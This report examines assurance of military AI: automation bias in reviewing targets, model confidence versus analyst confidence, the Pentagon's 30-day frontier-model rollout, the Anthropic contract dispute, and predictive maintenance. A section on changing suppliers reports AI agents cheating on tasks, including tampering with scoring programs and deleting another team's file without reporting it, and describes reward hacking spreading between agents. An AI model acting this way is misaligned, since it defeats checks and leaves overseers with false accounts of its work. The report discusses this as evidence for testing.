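Now suppose the tool sends the same team 1,000 items a day, 50 of them wrong. The team has to hurry, so it catches only 20 per cent of the errors and misses 40 a day. The workload is 20 times as large, but the team misses 80 times as many errors, because each error is now four times as likely to get through. A single reviewer on an eight-hour shift would have 29 seconds for each item, down from almost ten minutes.

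Twenty teams reviewing 50 items each would together miss ten errors a day. To get back to 0.5 a day without more staff, developers would have to cut the tool's error rate from 5 per cent to about 0.06 per cent, or one item in 1,600. Even that might not be enough, because people relax when a tool is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiment the advice was often wrong, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than a good tool would.

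The fall from 80 to 20 per cent is an assumption. None of these experiments measured how the catch rate changes when the daily load grows twentyfold, which a unit planning to speed up its targeting would need to know. The example also leaves out items that the tool never shows anyone. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns that AI can determine which options reach a commander. Reviewers cannot catch errors in material the tool discards, so testers have to sample that material separately.

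Slowing down or removing the tool can also make analysis worse. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 participants 50 news articles about a poison gas attack in Syria and asked them to brief a military leader. Finding the relevant reports is a large part of such work, and only about a third of the articles were directly useful. Under time pressure, participants with AI search and summaries produced better assessments than those without, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. The trial was designed to measure the tool's benefit, not how often people catch its mistakes.

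### A model's score and an analyst's confidence

Reviewers could spend their time better if they knew which outputs were doubtful. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied how to convey such doubt in British intelligence. They work at CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, and did the study for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. They drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to fictitious AI findings about election security.

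The officials questioned the AI findings much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could understand. Their technical knowledge varied so much that the experts dominated the discussion, and one official felt unable to make a decision. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend giving everyone an assessment in plain language, with technical details available on request and a short optional briefing before important decisions.

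British analysts already express uncertainty in two ways. The Probability Yardstick assigns ranges of probability to words such as "likely", and a separate confidence rating describes the strength of the evidence. Slides from the National Academies give a similar scale on which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. In the scheme that Nitzl and colleagues used, high confidence requires good information from several kinds of collection, while fragmentary information justifies only low confidence. An analyst can consider an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement.

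A model's confidence score differs from an analyst's confidence in a judgment. The model calculates the score for one output from the input it receives and the patterns it learned in training. If the score is well calibrated, labels with a score of 0.9 are right nine times out of ten on data similar to the test data. An analyst cannot learn from the score whether the image is out of date, whether the enemy has built a decoy, or whether an intercepted message contradicts the label. If a model gives the label "barracks" a score of 0.95 on a three-year-old photograph and the analyst has no other source, the analyst should still have low confidence that soldiers live there today.

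Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce the technical measurements to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine these into a rating of statistical confidence. Analysts would consider this rating among other factors when they choose a probability term and describe their confidence, and would remain responsible for the judgement. The proposal is sensible, but it rests on what people said they wanted and on one exercise. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) says it is unclear how analysts use uncertainty information from AI models, or how that information affects their reliance on the models.

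### Remedies

Training is the most widely recommended remedy, but the military evidence for it is indirect. West Point cadets did better than the public, yet nobody randomly assigned them to training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent medical work suggesting that AI helps doctors more when they also receive AI-literacy training. Training has to help people tell good advice from bad. A warning alone may only make them ignore all advice from the AI, which is one explanation Dobos and colleagues offer for their result.

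Researchers have more thoroughly tested changes to what reviewers see, with mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled items with different kinds of AI assistance. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict with evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct label by about half compared with no assistance. Showing a verdict with a confidence score cut them by about 30 per cent. When raters saw evidence without a verdict, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. This supports letting reviewers examine the evidence before they see the recommendation, although the study tested withholding the verdict, not delaying it. *From Text to Trust* (2025) compared AI-written analysis presented in steps with analysis presented all at once, and neither significantly changed accuracy or reliance.

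Offering people alternatives looks more promising. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people the AI's two leading answers on 122 items where the AI had low confidence. Human accuracy rose from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent on items the AI had got right. It rose by 5.3 points on items the AI had got wrong, but that rise could be due to chance. The National Intelligence University found that professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see, whichever level they chose.

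Seeded errors are mistakes that supervisors plant in the work to keep reviewers alert. Researchers regularly use planted errors to measure over-reliance. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, participants generally judged AI-written plans and drafts less accurately when these contained planted errors. But none of these experiments compared reviewers who regularly meet planted errors with reviewers who never do, so they do not show whether seeding improves vigilance. Seeding would at least let supervisors measure vigilance. If they planted ten realistic errors a day among the 1,000 items in the example, and removed the errors before anyone acted on them, 20 working days would be enough to show that the team was catching about 20 per cent of errors rather than 80.

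## New language models for military staff within thirty days

A trial of how well staff catch a tool's errors applies only to the version they used, and under current American policy that version may soon be out of date. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange for the latest frontier models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly large language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The department plans to offer them to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors through its GenAI.mil portal.

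### The strategy and Memorandum 11

Hegseth mainly argues that military AI is a race, in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a system's behavior matches what people want. The 30-day target is also a primary criterion for buying future models, so a slow supplier could lose contracts. The AI office must report monthly on how quickly the strategy's main projects deploy their systems. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. A tool that staff trust too much would do well on speed and usage, and its errors would lower its measured effect on missions only if someone noticed them.

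A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. This includes the department's own testing rules but not acts of Congress, such as the order to assess major AI systems with one standard framework. Hegseth mentioned testing and certification in a sentence about eliminating "blockers", which could mean either that tests are blockers or that something is blocking the tests. The strategy contains no plan for what testers should do during the 30 days.

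Assurance is more prominent in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It is one of the memorandum's four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must test the AI they adopt and make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That goes beyond an ordinary assurance case, and no tester could try every such circumstance, so agencies will have to decide which ones count.

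Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, directs no money to it and requires new models within a month. They are partly right. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance and to submit standard test methods. It therefore names the people who must write the rules, but no office that must test a given model before staff use it. Kane and Chaudhry are also right about money, since the memorandum proposes an AI test range that depends on future appropriations. The one-month deadline, however, comes from Hegseth's strategy. The memorandum calls for advanced models "without delay" and sets no number of days.

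*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects the four pillars to become requirements in suppliers' contracts, which would give the department a way to demand evidence from developers.

### The case for speed

Even Kane and Chaudhry think the department was right to remove many of the old barriers. Before software can run on a military network, an official must normally accredit its security, and vendors can wait a long time for this. In October the Army opened Project Gatekeeper to shorten the process, and it plans to use frontier models to speed up the security tests, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full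 potential", as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports.

GenAI.mil has been slow to add models. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Both had cleared the security level for sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns how safely a system stores and processes data, so it is no evidence that the model's answers are right.

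Delay can also make staff less safe, because a new model often makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces. An opponent who updates faster may also gain an advantage that testing cannot recover.

Hegseth also expects faults to show up faster in use than in planning. Operators try a tool, report problems within days and receive a corrected version. This works when users can see an error and undo it. A sergeant will probably notice a travel form with the wrong date. But an officer who reads a summary of forty reports may never learn that it left out the important one, in which case nobody will report the fault.

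### Who will do the testing?

Kane and Chaudhry worry that the department will field models before anyone has worked out how they fail. They cite HalluLens, a test on which frontier models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. The test dates from 2025, and current models probably do better, but the wide range is a reason to test each model. They add that rushing can slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures haven't been identified and then work around it.

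On 1 May the department went from one frontier vendor on its most highly classified networks to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry say that it did not add evaluation staff, test facilities or legal capacity to match. If each vendor released a major model every three months, evaluators would receive 32 models a year instead of four, or about one every eleven days. If each model took 30 days to test, evaluators would usually be working on two or three at once.

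Meanwhile, the Pentagon has cut staff at its independent weapons-testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found the cuts had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Troops can often work around a weakness they know about, so the missing documentation may matter as much as the shortfalls. The Pentagon has also stopped publishing the office's test reports. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts as a saving, while critics expect costly mistakes.

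These cuts have weakened the department's best-known source of independent review, and neither the strategy nor the memorandum assigns another independent body to test new language models. The office deals mainly with weapons, though, so the cuts do not show that anyone has skipped tests on a chatbot.

### The dispute over permitted uses

The department added the new vendors after a dispute with Anthropic about who decides what a military model may do. Claude was the first frontier model on classified American networks. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's strategy called for "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts, and Anthropic refused them in February. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from military systems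 within 180 days. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the arguments in court. The department feared that a company that could change a model's guardrails and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could make it stop working. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the government, arguing that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former security officials called the designation a pretext for retaliation and warned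 that it threatens every defence contractor.

So far each side has won once. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record as "slim". In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a broader law, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department cannot rely on models that are never updated. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so as of 20 November, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.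 Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026).

For assurance, a vendor's restriction matters if it could cut off a system that a unit needs at the time. A model can also be too unreliable for a lawful use, so whoever wins in court, someone still has to write down which uses the test evidence supports. Doing that well takes both the developer, which knows what it has tested, and the military, which knows the mission.

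Memorandum 11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause protects the supply of AI, but it should also help testers, because they will know when a vendor has changed a model and their old results no longer apply.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard to assure

An assurance case starts from a defined scope, and a general-purpose chatbot barely has one. The Pentagon describes its version of ChatGPT as an aid to unclassified document work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. In logistics alone, one person might ask it to reword an email and another to calculate how much ammunition a convoy can carry. An error would have very different consequences in the two cases, and different people would have a chance to catch it. Because the model has no single risk profile,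 it makes more sense to assure one version of it doing a stated job with particular instructions, data and users.

Many tools can share a model, so one update may change them all at once. If 200 tools run on the same model and each needs two days of checks, every new version creates 400 days of work, enough to keep about 19 testers busy for a month.

A change of supplier raises the same problem. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still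 using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in Faisal's report and in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
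| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

On this test, Grok 4.7 cheated twelve times as often as Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated a fifth as often as Claude. An office that replaced Claude with either model could not learn of the change from its old tests of Claude. The developer's name is also a poor guide, since the cheating rates of Google's three models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent.

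These figures come from civilian computer work, and the military versions of the models may differ from those that Gray Swan tested. The figures therefore cannot be used to predict how often an agent would cheat on a military task, for example by clearing a backlog of overdue inspections by marking them complete. But the differences between models are large enough to justify new tests every time a model is replaced.

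A model can also behave differently when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. The share was 94 per cent when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. A low rate of cheating in tests of single agents is therefore weak evidence about a network in which agents share their work, such as the one the Pentagon is building for commanders.

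Cheating is also hard to count. Testers usually depend on people or other language models to spot it, and both can be unreliable, according to Efroni (2026) in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. For the same reason, Britain's AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds. To address this, Efroni builds known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

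### Developers' tests as evidence

The department could save time by relying on developers' own safety tests, which supply most of the public data on model safety, according to InternetUA. A developer can start testing long before release and knows how it trained the model. But it wants to sell the model, and it chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. The version it tested may have different safeguards from the one the military will use. Few of its tests will resemble the work of a supply office or an intelligence staff.

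The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence over faith in institutions. A buyer can get some of this evidence with little effort by asking which exact version the developer tested, obtaining the questions and raw answers, and repeating a random sample on the version it is about to receive. If the results match, the rest of the developer's report becomes more credible, though only for the tasks it covers. The buyer also needs its own private test questions, because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without having the skill. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason.

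### What thirty days could hold

Thirty days would allow a useful test if the department prepared most of it before the release. Testers could begin with a regression set, a fixed collection of tasks that they run on every new version to find what has got worse. Suppose the old model gets 950 of 1,000 tasks right and the new one gets 960. The new model may have corrected 40 old errors and made 30 new ones. If 25 of the new errors involve converting map coordinates, any tool that converts coordinates should stay on the old version. Staff who had learned where the old model was weak would not expect the new errors, so the testers should publish them along with the score. Testers could run the set in a day or two and spend the rest of the first week studying the failures.

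In the second and third weeks, staff from the offices that will use the model could do their normal work with both versions, without knowing which was which. Testers would plant some errors in the source documents and some loopholes in the agents' tasks. They could not cover all 200 tools, so they should concentrate on those in which an error would do the most harm.

The department could use the remaining days for a limited release. A few hundred people would use the new model for work that others already check, while reviewers examined a random sample of its output. Before the release, the department would have to name the official who can order a return to the old version and set the conditions for withdrawal, such as a leak of restricted data or more than a certain number of serious errors in the sample. The old version must still be running, so contracts should require vendors to keep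 it available for some months. The 30 days start at public release, so the department would have more time if a vendor supplied the model weeks earlier.

Reviewers would still miss rare errors. If they found no serious error in 600 outputs, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.5 per cent. If three million people each asked one question a day, a rate just under that limit could still produce nearly 15,000 serious errors a day. Reviewers also could not learn in a month whether staff check the model less carefully after half a year of good answers, or how an agent behaves once it has built up a long memory of past work. An enemy can spend far longer than 30 days looking for inputs that make the model fail.

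A month is also too short for a realistic trial of a targeting tool at wartime speed. The department could give staff a new model for drafting and office work within 30 days, but change the model in Maven only after a separate trial. The strategy's public text does not distinguish between these uses.

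## Logistics: predicting which parts will fail

A warning that a part is wearing out often leaves mechanics days or weeks to check it, far longer than reviewers have to check a target in wartime. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and past records to judge when equipment needs work. Without it, mechanics either wait for a part to break or replace it on a fixed schedule. A schedule might require a new tyre every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition, while the aim of a forecast is to replace the tyre shortly before it fails. The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year to maintain its weapon systems, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

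### From sensor readings to a repair

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA*, a guide to the service's forecasting software, describes two methods. One applies machine learning to records of past failures. If one type of pump tends to fail at around 2,000 flying hours, a pump of that type with 1,900 hours is due for attention. The other method compares sensor readings with a model of the system's health, so it might flag a pump that is losing pressure after only 500 hours. This second method works only for faults that the sensors can detect. The software, which the company C3 AI helped to develop, turns the results into alerts. The Air Force has made it the official system for this work, according to Hardin's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*.

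Getting the data off the equipment can be harder than analysing it. GAO found that in 2022 Army crews had too few portable computers to collect readings from their vehicles and helicopters. The Navy had gone from one sensor reading an hour to one a second, but its ships had little bandwidth for sending the data ashore. When the software produces an alert, a mechanic can inspect the part, order a replacement or do nothing. Any repair then goes into the records that engineers use to train the software's next version.

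Better data also helps mechanics work out what has already broken. When the Air Force bought the C-130J transport aircraft, it did not buy access to detailed system data, because it expected the aircraft to diagnose itself. Mechanics got something closer to a car's "check engine" light, so they replaced the part most likely to be at fault, then the next most likely, a habit they call "swaptronics". This also damages the maintenance records. If a mechanic replaces five parts to fix one fault, a model that counts every removal as a failure will learn from four false examples. *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a 'revolution' in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026) describes a tool called AMATS that lets mechanics read the fault data, find the cause and forecast when the fault might return.

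### What the services had achieved by 2022

The Pentagon issued its first predictive maintenance policy in 2002 and told the services in 2007 to fund and begin the work. In 2022, GAO found that none of them had fully adopted it on any weapon system. The Army had put sensors on all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, but it did not regularly use forecasts to replace parts or postpone scheduled work on any of its aircraft. The Navy had tested crews' responses to forecasts on only one ship, the destroyer USS Mason. The Air Force was forecasting failures for a small number of components on aircraft such as the KC-135 tanker.

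The services reported some successes. Sensors on an Apache detected a faulty gearbox that might have failed within a few hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Army believed that forecasts had prevented four serious accidents and avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawks over six years. The Navy estimated that it had avoided 29 emergency landings by H-1 helicopters. It also reported an 80 per cent fall in episodes in which F/A-18 pilots were impaired by problems such as lack of oxygen, after it introduced a forecasting tool in 2019.

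The Apache case is good evidence that a forecast can catch a dangerous fault, because mechanics can examine the gearbox. The fleet-wide figures are weaker evidence, because avoided costs depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the tool, and other repairs might explain part of the fall in pilots' episodes. Army officials acknowledged that they lacked the data to show cause and effect. The services' examples also left out false warnings and missed failures, which must be weighed against the successes.

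GAO recommended that each service put one body in charge, write a plan with milestones, set measurable goals, and monitor and report the results.

### Progress by 2026

By January 2026 the services had carried out nine of the 16 recommendations, according to GAO:

| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Plan with milestones | Done | Open | Done | Done |
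| Measurable goals | Open | Open | Done | Open |
| Monitoring and reporting | Open | Open | Done | Open |

Three services have therefore organised the work without deciding how to measure its success. The Army expects to develop its measures in 2027. The Air Force was due to finish its measures by December 2025 but had not sent GAO an update a month later. The Navy now tracks measures including maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures.

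AI tools for predicting part failures are spreading slowly. DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026) reports that most Air Force efforts are still experiments or market research. The service already uses forecasting software for the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130, and plans to add AI maintenance tools to the B-52 bomber within a year. An official said in McDonald's *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* (2026) that the service's engine tools are typically for commercial-type engines, and that civilian operators have also used the tools on those engines. In October the Marine Corps began giving an AI tool to squadrons that fly the Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, after lawmakers questioned the aircraft's sharply falling readiness rates (Seck, 2026, *Marine Corps Osprey squadrons get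 AI tool to boost readiness rates*).

The largest recent gain is in maintenance costs, where AMATS has saved $180 million, according to Roza. The effect on availability is less clear. DefenseScoop reported in *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply, predictive maintenance* (2026) that about 62 to 64 per cent of Marine aircraft could fly their missions in April. If that share rises, the cause could be more spare parts or less flying rather than the forecasts. The Marines could measure the forecasts' effect by giving the tool to some squadrons a few months before others and comparing the two groups.

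### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 parts of one type, ten of which are about to fail, and the software detects 90 per cent of failing parts but gives false alarms on 5 per cent of sound ones. It will flag nine of the ten failing parts and about 50 of the 990 sound ones, so nine of its 59 warnings, or roughly 15 per cent, will be right.

There are so many more sound parts than failing ones that a small error rate among the sound parts produces more false warnings than correct ones, even when the software detects most of the failing parts. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. The software classifies 95 per cent of the parts correctly, but a useless program that never gave a warning would classify about 99 per cent correctly.

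The warnings still help. A part with a warning is about 15 times as likely to fail as one picked at random, and mechanics can find nine of the ten bad parts by inspecting 59 parts instead of all 1,000. But they need to know how often to expect false alarms. Lieutenant General William Swan, the head of Marine aviation, told reporters that a forecast with a probability of "90% or so" would be good enough. If he meant detecting 90 per cent of failures, the software in the example already does that. If he meant that 90 per cent of warnings should be right, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

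GAO cites an airline that says more than 95 per cent of its warnings are valid. Software can reach such a figure by warning only when a failure is almost certain, so a buyer should also ask how many failures came without a warning.

Too many false warnings can lead crews to ignore the true ones. In the Navy's first shipboard trial, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who acted on the prompts more often in a second trial. It made both changes together, so the trial cannot show which mattered more.

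### How costs set the threshold

Forecasting software usually estimates a probability of failure, and engineers choose the probability at which it gives a warning. Lowering this threshold catches more failures but causes more parts to be removed needlessly. *Electronic Prognostics and Health Management* (Feldman, 2008) included false alarms in a simulation of whether forecasting failures in aircraft electronics saves more money than it costs.

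The best threshold depends on the cost of removing a sound part, *F*, and the extra cost of letting a bad one fail in service, *M*. If the probability of failure is *p*, leaving the part in place costs *pM* on average, and removing it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Removal is cheaper when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Failures of a hydraulic pump on the KC-135 suggest a realistic value for *M*. In 2018 a pump failed on a tanker landing in Spain, and the aircraft waited five days for repairs because the base had no spare. The same thing happened about two dozen times in four years and cost the Air Force an estimated $6.6 million in downtime, according to Federal News Network's *Air Force has high hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness*. That makes *M* about $275,000. If a needless removal costs $20,000, mechanics should replace any pump with more than a 7 per cent chance of failing. Replacing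 the pumps after all 59 warnings in the example would waste $1 million on sound pumps but save almost $2.5 million by preventing failures. If a needless removal cost $60,000, the threshold would rise to 18 per cent. Replacing every pump with a warning would then lose money, and mechanics would do better to inspect the pumps first.

The threshold for removing a part is much lower when its failure can bring down an aircraft. *Could this device help catch Osprey clutch problems before disaster?* (Losey, 2025) reports that faulty gears and clutches in Ospreys killed more than a dozen service members in the years up to 2025. If a failure would destroy a $100 million aircraft and a needless removal costs $20,000, the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent, even without counting the crew's lives. One of the 941 parts without a warning is about to fail, so each has a risk of about 0.1 per cent. That is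 above the threshold, so the lack of a warning is not enough reason to leave such a part in place.

### Adding an inspection or replacing one

A wrong forecast that adds inspections mostly wastes money, but one that replaces a scheduled inspection can cause a crash, because that inspection may have been the last chance to find the fault.

Suppose a scheduled inspection finds 95 per cent of failing gearboxes and the software finds 90 per cent. The inspection alone misses one failing gearbox in 20. If the air force uses both, and their misses are independent, it misses one in 200. If it drops the inspection and relies on the software, it misses one in ten, twice as many as before it bought the software.

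The US Army has a formal way to make this change. *ADS-79-HDBK Rev. D*, a design handbook in the EverySpec library, describes condition-based maintenance (CBM) credits, which change the rules for inspecting or removing a part according to its measured condition and actual use. A credit can lengthen or shorten a part's life in service, but it must not increase the system's baseline risk. This test is sensible because it compares the forecast with the inspection it would replace.

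Passing the test takes a lot of evidence about missed failures. To rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent, the software would have to catch about 300 failing parts in a row. If ten in every 1,000 parts were failing, engineers would need records from about 30,000 parts. Few military fleets have that many gearboxes, so engineers would probably have to damage some deliberately and run them on a test stand. A tool that only adds inspections needs much less evidence. A squadron could judge whether its warnings justified the extra inspections from a few months of records showing what mechanics found after each one.

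In 2022 the Army, Navy and Marine Corps did not regularly use forecasts to postpone scheduled maintenance on any aircraft, and officials told GAO that it was especially important not to set aside safety-critical maintenance. But the Navy had used the same principles to adjust maintenance intervals for H-1 helicopter parts, including main rotor gearboxes, and estimated that this avoided $100 million in costs over five years. A saving that large suggests that the Navy lengthened some intervals.

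Crews can also make the change without anyone approving it. All four services said their maintenance staff were overburdened, and a tired mechanic may hurry through an inspection if the software shows the part as healthy. The same could happen with paperwork. According to DefenseScoop, the Air Force uses AI to check documents for the KC-46 tanker's airworthiness evaluation and flag abnormalities for engineers. If the engineers stop reading the rest of the documents, the AI will have replaced their check instead of adding a second one.

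### Forecasts that change their own data

When a mechanic replaces a part before it breaks, no one sees whether the forecast of failure was right. A workshop can confirm the fault in a broken part on a test bench, but a test of a part that still works may find nothing wrong. The warning may have been false, or the part might have failed 20 hours later.

How clerks label the removed parts then affects the next version of the model. If mechanics remove all 59 parts in the example and clerks record every removal as a failure, the training data will contain 50 failures that never happened, and the new model will probably give more false alarms. If the clerks record all 59 as sound, the new model will learn to treat the signs of nine real faults as harmless. Its detection rate may then fall just as commanders come to rely on it more because the fleet's safety record is improving.

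To avoid this, mechanics need to record which removals followed a forecast, and workshops need to take apart a sample of those parts to check for wear. GAO reports that the Air Force has proposed measures that would track such removals separately. A squadron could also ignore a random selection of warnings about parts that can fail harmlessly, such as cabin lights but not gearboxes, and count how many fail.

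### Spare parts in wartime

Forecasts also help the services decide how many spares to carry. An Air Force unit deploys with a package of parts meant to last 30 days. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques, 2024) tested whether machine learning could choose these parts better, using past data from the A-10C attack aircraft. The Air Force's existing method assumes a probability distribution for failures and predicted poorly for many parts. The AI model made better predictions at much lower cost. However, the existing method came close to the AI's performance once it was updated with data, which means that much of the improvement did not require AI.

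Zhang and colleagues doubt that peacetime data will be adequate for war. Aircraft may fly more often and in harsher places, and failures that were too rare to predict may become common. Regular retraining would help a model adapt, but a unit has to pack its first 30 days of parts before there are any wartime failures to train on. For parts that rarely fail, the researchers suggest adjusting the model to predict too many failures instead of too few. This protects the unit if the depot has enough stock to supply the extra parts.

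The spare parts needed to act on a forecast are often unavailable. In 2022 Air Force officials had no additional KC-135 spares for predictive maintenance, and new parts can take from days to years to arrive. Forecasts can make a shortage worse at first, because units ask for a replacement before they hand in the old part for repair. In the example, mechanics would need ten spares if they waited for parts to break, but 60 if they replaced every part with a warning, including one spare for the failure the software missed.

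**One mistake can also affect every aircraft that uses the same software.** Suppose a fleet moves to a desert, and dust changes the vibration readings (an example of data drift) so that the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent. The software would then give about 200 false warnings for the same 1,000 parts. A depot with 100 spares could run out while most of the aircraft were sound, leaving none for those with real faults. If the dust hid real wear instead, the same kind of part could fail across the fleet within weeks.

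The evidence for this danger is indirect. *Undisclosed number of Ospreys grounded until clutch-related part fixed* (Losey, 2023) reports that in February 2023 an undisclosed number of Ospreys in three services stopped flying until mechanics could replace one component linked to the engine. The cause was mechanical, but it shows how one shared weakness can halt aircraft in several services at once. A faulty forecast could do the same if commanders grounded every aircraft it flagged.

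A service can limit the damage by giving each new version to one squadron first and by requiring a person to approve orders when the number of warnings suddenly rises. It can also keep a reserve of critical spares that mechanics may use only for confirmed faults.

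## Aircraft: the X-62A's learned pilot and the YFQ-42A crash

A mechanic usually has days to act on a forecast about a gearbox, but a wrong command from software flying an aircraft can cause a crash within seconds. In 2023 machine-learning software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 without an accident. In April 2026 the YFQ-42A, a prototype drone fighter, crashed shortly after take-off because of a fault in its autopilot, which was probably conventional software rather than machine-learning software.

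### From the simulator to a crewed opponent

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 and chose dogfighting as the test problem. In August 2020 AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, five rounds to none. The agent could risk collisions in the simulator without endangering anyone, and according to The Washington Times (2024), nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

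The X-62A was a convenient next step because it has two seats and engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four teams flew it at Edwards Air Force Base in California against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. A safety pilot sat on board to take over if anything went wrong. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The programme had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more but lost a cheap chance to find such differences. Having a safety pilot on board made that decision easier to defend.

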